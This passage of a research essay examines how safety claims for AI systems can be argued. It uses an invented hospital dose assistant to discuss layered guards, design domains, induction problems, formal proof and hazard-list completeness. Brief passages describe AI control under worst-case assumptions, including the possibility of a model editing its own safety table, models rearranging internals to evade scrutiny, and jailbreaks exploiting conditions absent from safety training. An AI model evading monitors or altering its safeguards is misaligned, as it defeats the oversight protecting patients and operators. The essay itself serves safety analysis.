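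Burton and Herd describe the overall problem as a gap between the failure rate developers estimate and the rate that occurs in use. Statistics can narrow part of the gap, but for the rest, developers need arguments about which assumptions are reasonable. For complex systems, Burton and Herd think the key is to acknowledge the remaining uncertainty and restrict the conditions of use to compensate.

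### Layered designs around a part nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set a higher standard. For a critical system such as an aircraft's flight controls, they want engineers to understand almost completely what the system does, how it does it and in what environment. The argument should have no gaps, and engineers have to record any remaining doubt and show that the risk from it is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby call a safety case "indefeasible" if no credible new information would change the verdict.

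They think learned components can't meet this standard, because training produces behaviour that nobody fully understands. So they propose making the safety claim depend as little as possible on the learned part, with simpler, well-understood components that monitor it and take over when necessary. The surroundings then need to resemble the past only in the few respects that these simpler components rely on. For example, a drone under AI control might be safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI commands.

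This works less well for a car, because a guard that prevents collisions needs the locations of other road users. If it gets them from the same learned vision system that drives the car, it will miss whatever that system misses. In the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching her classification among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output could not have usefully checked the car's actions.

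A guard with its own simple radar avoids the problem but can do little except brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear plant, where one system runs the reactor, a second keeps it within limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, one learned system would drive, a different learned system would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort. If the first system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the second might detect an unidentified obstacle and change lanes, avoiding an emergency stop. Bloomfield and Rushby give the second system little credit for safety because both learned systems may fail on the same difficult scene. Its main purpose is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

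The model, the checker and the table of maximum doses that the pharmacists wrote already give the hospital most of these layers. But the table protects patients only if the weight is right. Suppose the model copies patients' weights from the doctors' notes into the record, and the table's software reads them from there. If the model enters 80 kilograms for a child who weighs 20, the table will allow four times the child's maximum dose. The hospital can prevent this by sending the weight to the table's software directly from the ward's scales.

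Bloomfield and Rushby expect general rules about ethics or conduct to provide only weak assurance for general-purpose models such as chatbots, because a guard would need to understand the situation before it could apply the rules.

### Limiting where the system works

The hospital can also limit the dose assistant to cases that resemble the ones it has tested. An *operational design domain* is a stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, and nobody claims that the system is safe outside them. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, may approve them for motorways but not for city streets. The dose assistant's domain might include adults between 50 and 120 kilograms, 200 established drugs, a kidney test from the past 24 hours and one version of the model. A pharmacist would work out the dose for every other order.

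Restricting the domain removes some of the hospital's problems. The assistant's high error rate on new drugs no longer matters if it never handles them, and the hospital knows what to sample in its tests. But some component has to recognise when an order falls outside the domain, and that component needs a safety argument too. Checking a drug against a list is easy, but it is harder to notice that a patient has had part of their stomach removed if the only mention is in an old scanned letter.

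Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain further, with a different guard for each part. A car might use radar and hard braking in heavy traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control on an open road. The hospital could keep separate tables of maximum doses for children, for adults and for patients with kidney disease, as long as it could reliably choose the right table for each patient.

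A developer can also misuse a domain by narrowing it after a test until only the successes remain. If the assistant fails on blood thinners, the hospital can exclude blood thinners, then orders from the night shift, and continue with each new failure. After enough exclusions, the assistant may be safe only for orders that nobody needed help with. Reynolds recommends stating the claim before the test and having outsiders examine it, though neither step fully prevents this narrowing.

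General-purpose models are the hardest case because people can use them for almost anything. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that even a car on public roads operates in an open environment, where some conditions are unknown or unknowable and the mix of conditions changes over time. A chatbot's users are at least as varied, and some are trying to make it misbehave. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, the hazards of such a model depend on what people do with it, so no single analysis can cover them.

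Khlaaf nevertheless proposes extending operational design domains to general-purpose models by sorting the conditions of use into categories and assessing hazards within each. For the dose assistant, the categories might cover who uses the model, what task they use it for, which records it can access and what actions it can take. Habli and colleagues also want to judge a general-purpose model as part of the system that uses it. The model's developer would make a separate argument about its dangerous capabilities and built-in protections, which the hospital would use in its safety case.

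This seems the right approach for the hospital, which can control what the model sees and what happens to its output. It is less useful to a company that sells one model to millions of people for any purpose. The company can forbid certain uses in its terms, but that doesn't prevent people from using the model outside its domain. An agent that writes and runs its own code could also move outside its domain halfway through a task.

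The supplier and the hospital also hold different evidence. The supplier knows which version of the model is running and how it was trained, while only the hospital can observe its own orders and pharmacists. If the supplier won't say when it changes the model, Reynolds would let the hospital make only a narrower or conditional claim.

### Monitoring for novelty and near misses

Resemblance can weaken after the hospital has argued for it, so someone has to keep checking. One method is *anomaly detection*, also called out-of-distribution detection, in which software flags inputs unlike those in the training or testing data. An order combining six drugs that never appeared together in that data might go straight to a pharmacist.

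Burton and Herd find it hard to support a safety claim with such detectors. Developers can't define an unfamiliar input precisely unless they can first define a familiar one, and they couldn't do that for pedestrians. Truly strange inputs are rare, so developers have few to test the detector with. A model may also fail on an input that looks ordinary. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich warns that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. A detector may treat a new situation as familiar if the difference doesn't show up in its measurements. For example, if the hospital's laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, many of the numbers could still fall within the usual range.

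Near misses are another source of information, and a busy hospital has plenty of them. Under the fault tree's original figures, the model would propose 30 wrong doses among 3,000 orders each day. The checker would stop 27 and miss three, or 21 a week. The pharmacists would correct about 20 of those 21, and about one would reach a patient.

If the checker shared the model's blind spots and missed 60% of its errors, the pharmacists would make about 120 such corrections a week. The hospital would probably notice within days, well before enough patients had been harmed to reveal a pattern. It could even detect the problem before relying on the assistant, in what Reynolds calls a shadow phase. The assistant would propose doses for real orders while staff still worked out the doses themselves, and the hospital would compare the two.

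A low number of near misses is harder to interpret. The pharmacists might make fewer corrections because the model has improved, or because they have stopped looking carefully. Some failures, such as the mix-up of records, produce no near misses, and the first sign may be a patient becoming ill.

### Doubts that nobody has named

Like a failure mode table, a list of defeaters covers only what somebody has thought of, so the hospital could remove every defeater on the list and still miss one that harms a patient. Reynolds concedes that observations never settle which defeaters belong on the list, and that an audit can't guarantee that people have thought of every important difference. On Burton and Herd's scale, this is the most severe uncertainty at the highest level, and people can resolve it only with knowledge from outside the system.

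Defenders of the case-by-case approach can reply that a written list can at least be corrected. A nurse who reads "the pharmacist approves every dose before a patient receives it" can point out that this doesn't happen at three in the morning. A general assurance that the system has performed well so far can't be corrected in this way. Simple guards and narrow domains also offer some protection against unlisted causes, because guards limit the consequences and narrow domains limit the number of strange cases.

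Neither reply shows how much doubt remains. Engineers have based their list of valve failures on decades of experience, and no valve has failed in a wholly new way for a long time. For a new language model, the hospital might ask several teams to look for defeaters until they stop finding new ones. Concluding that few remain would be another inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. On this view, the hospital would have to name the facts that support that inference, such as how different the teams were and how often similar teams had missed something important before.

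## The view that past observation cannot support the claim

The case-by-case view requires facts that connect observed cases to new ones. Some sceptics think that for advanced AI those facts are missing or don't last. If so, no hazard method can turn past observations into a sound claim that the system is safe. They argue that developers keep changing the system and that training leaves open what it will do in new conditions. These reasons are specific to AI, unlike Hume's general doubt about induction, which would apply equally to a feed pump.

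### Findings that expire

Astronomers could combine observations from different centuries because the solar system hardly changed in the meantime. AI developers change their models on purpose, so the first models a researcher studies can change before the researcher reaches the last. Even if every observation is accurate, the observations then don't all describe the same kind of system.

Safety findings would then hold only for a limited time, and sceptics expect that time to get shorter as AI systems do more of the work of changing AI systems. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* describes a rough scale of such changes, from systems that modify their own architecture or give themselves new tools, through models that rearrange their internal representations to evade scrutiny, to groups of models that cause harm together though each seems safe alone. Researchers who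 had found a warning sign inside one model might discover that the next model has no corresponding part to monitor.

Plans for safety research can also become outdated. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, was about to choose a team to develop machine-learning capabilities for its programme on mathematical safety guarantees. It stopped the selection because frontier models had improved so fast that it expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025).

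The hospital could answer part of this argument by requiring a fixed version of the model in its contract. A finding that will eventually stop being true is also still useful until then. But nobody knows in advance how long a finding will last, and the main guide is how long earlier findings lasted.

### Why more data can't separate "safe" from "saferous"

The second argument would apply even if the supplier never changed the model again. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) adapts Goodman's "grue" puzzle to AI safety. It defines "saferous" as safe while a given condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition can be any that holds throughout training but not in use. Because the condition holds throughout training, developers who train a model on safe responses are also training it on saferous ones.

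Suppose the condition is that a person typed the doctor's notes. This was true of every order in the dose assistant's training and trial, but next year the hospital will introduce dictation software. Every order so far is consistent with the assistant being either safe or saferous, but only a safe assistant will go on proposing good doses when the notes are dictated.

Probability theory shows why more typed orders wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule,

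P(safe, given the data) / P(saferous, given the data) = [P(safe) / P(saferous)] × [P(data, given safe) / P(data, given saferous)].

Both hypotheses predict the same results for typed orders, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the team starts 50% confident that the assistant is safe, 10% that it is saferous, and 40% that it gets one order in 1,000 wrong whatever the conditions. A trial of 10,000 typed orders without an error usefully almost rules out the third hypothesis, which had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing such a record. But the other two rise to about 83% and 17%, so the team also becomes more confident that the assistant is saferous. Another million typed orders would leave the odds of safe to saferous at five to one.

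A few hundred dictated orders could settle the matter for this condition, but a sceptic can then propose a new one that covers both typed and dictated notes and fails somewhere else. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares testing a computer system to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, which no test driver would think to try.

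Ebtekar and colleagues give a general proof by counting. Suppose only ten orders are possible, the assistant handles each either safely or dangerously, and the hospital has seen seven. Eight patterns of behaviour fit what it has seen, since each of the other three orders could go either way. For any one of those three, the assistant handles it safely in four of the patterns and dangerously in the other four. With n possible cases, k possible answers and m cases observed, k^(n−m) patterns fit the data, and each possible answer to an unseen case appears in an equal share of them.

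A learner can therefore do better than chance only if it favours some patterns before it sees any data, a preference called its *inductive bias*. Past success can't ultimately justify a bias, because the same counting argument applies when each "case" is a whole learning problem. Every possibility remains open for the next problem, however many the method has already solved.

Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that standard statistical guarantees can't justify assuming that new cases will resemble the test data. The guarantees themselves depend on a similar assumption, for example that training, test and later cases all come from one fixed distribution.

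This matters in practice because some real systems come close to being saferous. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Testing such a classifier on a thousand more photographs of ducks on ponds would not reveal the flaw, but testing it on one photograph of a duck on a lawn might. They also think that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work by introducing a condition that was absent from that training.

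### Relying less on past behaviour

One response is to prefer safety techniques that depend less on extending observations to new cases. Some sceptics have sketched a scale:

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Purely inductive | Testing a model's behaviour |
| Mostly inductive | Tracing the computations inside a model; *AI control*, which tries to keep a model safe even if it is hostile |
| Mostly deductive | Mathematical theories of how structure forms in a network during training |
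| Purely deductive | Formal proof; mathematical theories of idealised agents |

AI control uses worst-case assumptions in place of typical-case estimates. The hospital would assume that the model always proposes the most harmful dose the safeguards will let through, rather than estimate how often it makes mistakes. It could not use the pharmacists' miss rate of 0.05, because that rate comes from ordinary errors rather than errors chosen to be hard to notice. It could rely only on the table of maximum doses, so it would have to assume that every patient might get the maximum, including those whose kidneys can handle only half of it.

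This removes the dependence on the model's record, but to make the worst case tolerable, the pharmacists might have to tighten the table until the assistant was nearly useless. They would also need to know what the worst case includes. If the model could edit the table, the table would protect nobody, and the hospital has to investigate its own computers to find out whether the model can.

### What a proof would have to be about

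On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Officials at an emergency conference didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a mathematical proof of the warning program's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. In program verification, engineers write a specification of what a program should do and prove that any system that follows the program will satisfy it. Smith thinks they should call the result "relative consistency", since it establishes only that two descriptions agree. For example, a specification might require a program to take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program could return 1 and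 14 and still be proved correct, even though its designers wanted 2 and 7.

Designers can repair a specification like that once they notice the problem. The other gap, between the model and the world, is harder to close. The program and the specification both rest on a simplified model, and the one behind the warning system left out reflections from the moon. Smith also discusses a system for giving drugs, which might treat a patient's absorption rate as proportional to weight or body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. Engineers could prove that a program followed any of these formulas, but the proof wouldn't show whether the formula was accurate for real patients.

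*The Moonrise Problem* accepts this criticism but argues that engineers could, in principle, prove that a system would work in situations they hadn't foreseen. To show what such a proof could be about, it describes a hypothetical learned system that predicts many kinds of raw data, including radar readings, satellite images and newspaper text. Its builders can't teach it to recognise a nuclear exchange from examples, because the only real cases, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, are probably misleading, and people who invented examples would leave out the moon just as the specification's writers would. They would instead look inside the system for a variable it already uses to represent whether a nuclear exchange has begun, and connect the alarm to that.

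Engineers would then need to prove two things about the variable. The first is that it reflects a real pattern, which any better model would have to agree with wherever the old model had predicted correctly, as general relativity agrees with Newton's theory of gravity. The second is that a wide range of predictors, ideally including the human brain, would represent the same variable separately from everything else. That would give engineers a mathematical reason to think the variable matched what people mean by a nuclear exchange.

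The essay offers these as candidate properties, and no one has turned them into finished theorems. It also assumes without proof that the system predicts raw data well in unfamiliar conditions, which is a large uniformity assumption. The essay argues that a system without this ability probably isn't very dangerous yet. This may be fair for a system that could take over a country's defences, but a dose assistant can kill patients because it predicts badly. Human concepts can also stop marking out distinct groups. If manufacturers began selling every kind of vehicle between a car and a truck, this would happen to "truck", whatever anyone had proved about it. The essay suggests that the system could detect such a change and call in a person.

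### Formal guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Proof has become much easier. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Nobody has to trust these models, because a small checking program rejects any proof that contains a mistake. But the checker can't detect a mistake in the specification.

Proofs about neural networks are still narrow. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe neural network verification as an open problem. In one kind of task, a tool gets a network that recognises handwritten digits, one image and a small distance. It must either prove that the network gives every image within that distance the same label as the original, or find one that gets a different label. For a small dosing network, a similar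 proof might establish that adding half a kilogram to one patient's weight changes the dose by no more than 2%, but the dose could still be wrong at both weights.

Even here, many tools treat numbers as exact, while computers round them, so a borderline case can give different results on different software. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for such cases.

Language models are much harder to verify because they accept so many inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input to prove that a property always holds. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^47 possible inputs that are only ten words or fragments long. Proofs therefore need inputs with a restricted structure. The hospital could restrict them by giving the model only a form with fixed fields, but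 the model would then miss anything that didn't fit on the form.

For agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies. Programs that translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually produce well-formed statements, but often with the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. The most mature technique, monitoring an agent while it works, gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead it to complete its task safely.

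*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above a certain level of complexity. A cautious designer can still preserve safety by blocking whatever lacks a certificate, although this also blocks some useful behaviour.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a serious attempt to extend these methods. Ammann describes how its aims have changed in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. The 2024 plan was partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". Timely international agreement now looks less likely, so the programme concentrates on tools for AI-assisted proof and on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

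One of its more promising ideas is the *neural certificate*, a learned mathematical function whose existence implies that a system has some property. A classic hand-made example is a quantity that always falls as a system settles towards a stable state, such as the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. It may be hopeless to find such a function by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI could search for one and a much simpler program could check it. Ammann acknowledges that as proof gets easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

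### Proofs still need a model that fits the world

Formal proof does not escape induction, because the assumptions surrounding a proof include inductive ones. Paulson, who works on verification, says that theorems about the physical world are theorems about mathematical models of it, and that the world could depart from any model tomorrow. Calling formal proof about a deployed system "purely deductive" is therefore misleading, much as calling fault trees "deductive" was.

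*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this criticism of "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's behaviour against a safety specification and a model of the world. If the model is wrong in the relevant respect, the AI can pass the check and still cause a catastrophe. Some researchers hope to learn better models from experience, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to work on learned models with measurable error. But relying on that measurement in a new environment assumes the error will be similar there. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct.

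A proof about one set of network weights does not cover the weights after retraining, so the changing-system argument also applies to proofs, although AI may make them easy to redo.

Paulson still thinks verification is worth the effort, and the record supports this. The evidence Paulson cites suggests that bugs turn up in unverified code and not in verified code. Engineers have verified all the functions of seL4, the core of an operating system, but they still test its speed, the parts they left as assumptions, and whether its functions are what users intended. Proof can leave engineers with less to find out by observation. Ammann proposes checking one of the remaining things continuously, by comparing observations with the mathematical model while the system runs.

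### Hume's argument and predictions of disaster

Some people use Hume to argue in the opposite direction. Hume held that people learn what causes what only through experience, and nobody has experience of a superintelligent system. His argument therefore applies at least as strongly to a confident prediction that such a system will destroy humanity as to one that it won't. In the essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together". If an argument for disaster has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of being right.

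Those who make this reply recommend wider uncertainty and more study of existing systems. But wider uncertainty also counts against very low estimates of risk. Anyone who sees a 10% chance that later evidence will justify a risk estimate of at least 5% should already estimate the risk at 0.5% or more.

This is a strong reply to people who are sure of disaster. It is much weaker against someone who only refuses to accept a safety claim, because that person doesn't have to predict anything. Even if no one can support a prediction either way, someone still has to decide whether to deploy the system, and Hume's argument doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof.

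### Whether simpler hypotheses deserve more weight

The most natural reply to the "saferous" argument is that "saferous" deserves less weight than "safe", because it is "safe" with an arbitrary exception added. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a puzzle about the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, including 0. But taking the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three examples, and it turns 0 into 9.

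The preference for the first rule needs a defence, since how simple a rule looks depends on the language that describes it. In a language with a basic word for "saferous", "safe" would need the longer definition. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with *accessibility*. Roughly, a rule is more accessible the shorter the program that could produce it from the information a learner already has. A short program could settle on the first rule after one example, but nobody could single out the cubic formula before seeing all three examples, except by building the answers in.

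An idealised predictor that favours accessible rules provably does nearly as well as any rival, unless the rival's program already contains information about the answers. This is a real defence, but it guarantees only that no realistic alternative would be much better, not that the predictor will be accurate. No computer can run this predictor, and the theorem covers predictions in the form of probabilities, whereas a pharmacist has to approve or reject a dose.

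Spelda and Stritecky also give up on proving that induction is reliable and defend it as the best method available. They rely on a result by Schurz, who criticised Norton's theory. If a person weights m prediction methods by their past success, then after n rounds their success rate will be at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best method. With four methods, the gap is at most 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. But the best of the four may still be poor, and the person must survive the early mistakes to benefit from the later rounds. Survival is a reasonable assumption for doses that pharmacists check, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

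Some evidence suggests that neural networks favour simple rules. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They say it is still unknown whether this extends to a preference for short programs in general.

Even a well-supported preference for simplicity would not protect the hospital from every saferous assistant. The preference counts heavily against "safe unless exactly 26 leaves blow past", but hardly at all against conditions that a model can easily detect, such as whether the notes look like its training notes. In the water birds example, "look for water" may well be a simpler rule than "look at the bird", so the preference could favour the wrong rule.

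The hospital therefore has no reason to discard its record of 10,000 typed orders, which makes an error rate as high as one in 1,000 very unlikely on such orders. But it needs separate evidence that dictated notes make no difference, which could come from a shadow phase with dictated orders but not from more typed ones.

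## Whether a list of hazards can be complete

All four views depend on somebody thinking of what could go wrong, whether they record it as a failure mode, an unsafe command, a defeater or a line in a specification. All four therefore raise the question of whether any method can find all the hazards of a system nobody has operated, and how anyone would know if it had.

Nobody knows all of a new system's hazards, so analysts have no complete list to check theirs against. Researchers have instead compared lists with each other or with incident reports.

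### Experiments that compare methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in Stuttgart try fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. For each method, a group had two hours of training and two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements.

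The researchers counted the requirements in the nine lists and sorted them into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. These are the averages:

| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all reported types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than 5% of the time. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two, whose times didn't differ significantly. The students rated STPA significantly more applicable than FMEA, but their other ratings of how applicable, understandable and easy the methods were didn't differ significantly.

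The three averages in the first row of figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of the requirements the groups wrote down. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call them "recall", although that word usually means the share of everything there is to find that a method finds. All three methods could have missed the same requirement without changing the figures, and a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two. STPA's lead over FMEA may also be partly due to time, since the STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements but worked about 23% longer.

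Sulaman and colleagues found less difference between the methods in their study of a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already applied STPA to it. A second applied FMEA using the same documents, without looking at the first researcher's results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, in about the same time. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards as common to both, nine as unique to STPA and eight as unique to FMEA. (The agreement may be slightly weaker than this, because their list of matches pairs the 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 of the STPA ones.)

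Each analyst missed some hazards that seem important. The FMEA missed a false signal that makes the car brake unnecessarily. It also missed some hazards that arise from interactions between components, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found were interaction hazards. Most of the hazards that STPA missed involved component failures. The hazards it missed included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the joint-highest risk priority number in the FMEA, and an attacker who imitates a sensor.

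Neither analyst found a hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it seems an obvious hazard that a driver may pay less attention because the car brakes by itself.

Stefanakos and colleagues repeat a common view that STPA finds the causes older methods find, as well as others. Sulaman and colleagues cite a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supports this view, but point out that people involved in developing STPA had taken part in the earlier comparisons. The eight hazards found only by FMEA are weak evidence against the view, because each method had only one analyst and the differences could come from the analysts.

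### Two teams at a blood-thinner clinic

The hazards on a list can depend heavily on who compiles it. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier trial in which two groups applied FMEA to the same hospital process, and only a few risks appeared on both lists.

Their own study took place at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on the blood thinner warfarin. They formed two matched teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured brainstorm in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step.

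The FMEA team listed 72 risks and the SWIFT team listed 61. Only 16 of the FMEA team's risks fully matched a risk on the SWIFT team's list, and 14 more partially matched. The FMEA team marked 12 risks as both worth pursuing and in the highest risk category. None of these had a full match, and seven had no match, including the risk that somebody records an incorrect dose.

Both teams also largely missed poor communication with other services, especially family doctors, a serious problem that the service already knew about from earlier incident investigations. The diagram that both teams worked from covered only the steps under the service's own control. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the method. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples.

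If experienced staff can overlook this much in a service they work in every day, a team analysing a new AI system will probably overlook more.

### Comparisons on AI systems

For AI systems, nobody seems to have compared the hazards a method found with the harm that later occurred. The studies from 2025 and 2026 don't make this comparison.

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier study that came fairly close to comparing methods on such a system. It analysed a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship, though people still operated the model remotely. A version of FMEA that includes cyberattacks mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found more hazards in the interactions between components or people, such as an operator launching the ship when the dock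 hasn't given permission because other ships are leaving. A third method, based on diagrams of how people use and misuse a system, found hazards in the order of operations. Torkildson and colleagues conclude that the FMEA version finds fewer hazards than the other two, but they give no counts and say direct comparison is difficult because the methods start from different information.

More recent evidence is only indirect. Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and Mylius doesn't count how many more causes STPA finds than unstructured analysis.

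A list of hazards can also pass completeness checks and still omit a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser* reports an analysis with 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Every unsafe control action is linked to at least one hazard and has at least one safety constraint. These checks find missing links and constraints, but every score would still be 100% if the system had a sixteenth hazard that nobody had listed.

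Some newer tools help designers search records of past harm. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks historical incidents by their relevance to a new product, and describes an earlier tool, Farsight, that retrieves reports resembling a designer's prompt. Such tools can alert designers to hazards that others have already encountered, but are less likely to help with a hazard that is new to everyone. Language models can also analyze hazards. In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis of vehicles, they often identified the main malfunction but left out bends, slippery roads or poor visibility.

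The best recent evidence of gaps in existing lists comes from harm that has already happened. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They started with general categories of AI harm and added types such as compulsive use and over-reliance for cases that didn't fit.

They also linked harm more often to how people deployed, governed or misused a system than to defects in the model. At a school near Baltimore, for example, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An FMEA of the detector would surely include false alarms. But to see how serious a false alarm could be, analysts would also have to know that nobody had to confirm an alarm before police responded.

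Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional, because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure. The researchers also studied only incidents that somebody had made public, and didn't check whether any developer had predicted them.

### The "everything else" branch

An obvious way to deal with unlisted hazards is to add a branch called "everything else" and give it a probability. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, explains why this doesn't work. The essay is a commentary on a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about the risk that AI destroys humanity. In their model, disaster requires four safeguards to fail:

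- scientific barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a ban on research into such AI
- goals that keep powerful AI from destroying humanity
- people's ability to detect and disable AI with dangerous goals

Suppose each of four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The probability that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

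There may be other safeguards that nobody has thought of. If an analyst adds one entry for these and, knowing nothing about them, gives it a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 3.125%. If that entry turns out to contain four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. This is one-sixteenth of the original figure, even though the analyst's opinion of the four original safeguards hasn't changed.

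Unlisted causes of failure have the opposite effect. The invented hospital's original fault tree gave 5 wrong doses per 100,000 orders. A team that knows nothing about the unlisted causes might assume that together they are as likely to harm a patient as all the listed ones, which brings the total to about 10. If there are four unlisted paths, each as likely to do so as all the listed ones combined, the total is about 25.

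| Unknown items added | Risk of disaster, if they are safeguards | Wrong doses per 100,000 orders, if they are causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 5 |
| One | 3.125% | 10 |
| Four | 0.39% | 25 |

A real system could have both unknown safeguards and unknown causes, so the team can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. The unknown items may also affect the known ones. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra entry a number, or even a range, so that the total is meaningful only under a stated assumption about what is missing.

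This conclusion is right for human extinction, but too strong for systems that have been running for years. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital, which listed 36 failure modes, with two years of incident reports. Of 38 reported incidents, 25 matched a listed failure mode and 13 didn't. For that service, an "everything else" branch would be roughly half as large as all the listed failure modes combined, at least for the kinds of incident that staff report.

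A hospital with a new dose assistant has no such ratio. If it used the radiotherapy ratio, it would be assuming that the share of a language model's failures its staff overlook is no larger than the share of failures radiotherapy staff overlook in a service they already run.

### Why an incomplete list is still useful

Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that a method can be useful without finding every hazard. The radiotherapy team's table covered about two-thirds of the reported incidents, and the antibiotic tables that Shebl and colleagues studied covered 59%. If a hospital prevents the failures on such a list, its patients are safer, even if the list is incomplete.

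This is a good reason to use the methods, but it doesn't support a claim that the system is safe. Both tables described established treatments, so the staff could draw on years of experience. The incidents that Shebl and colleagues used had also happened before the teams met, so the exercise partly tested the teams' memory.

The share of hazards that a team finds can also differ from the share of harm it prevents. In the radiotherapy study, nine of the 13 unpredicted incidents were delays or problems with appointment times, and none of the 38 incidents was worse than minor. In the invented hospital, by contrast, the fault tree omitted only one path, the mix-up of records, but that path caused two-thirds of the harm.

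The low overlap between lists suggests using more than one method and more than one team. Potts and colleagues recommend this, along with using evidence from past incidents if there are any.

### Estimating what two teams missed

The overlap between two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many fish in the next catch have marks.

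Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the dose assistant and a second team lists 30, with 20 on both lists. Together they have found 50. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it found half of all the hazards there are, its list of 30 implies a total of 60, so both teams missed about 10. The general formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

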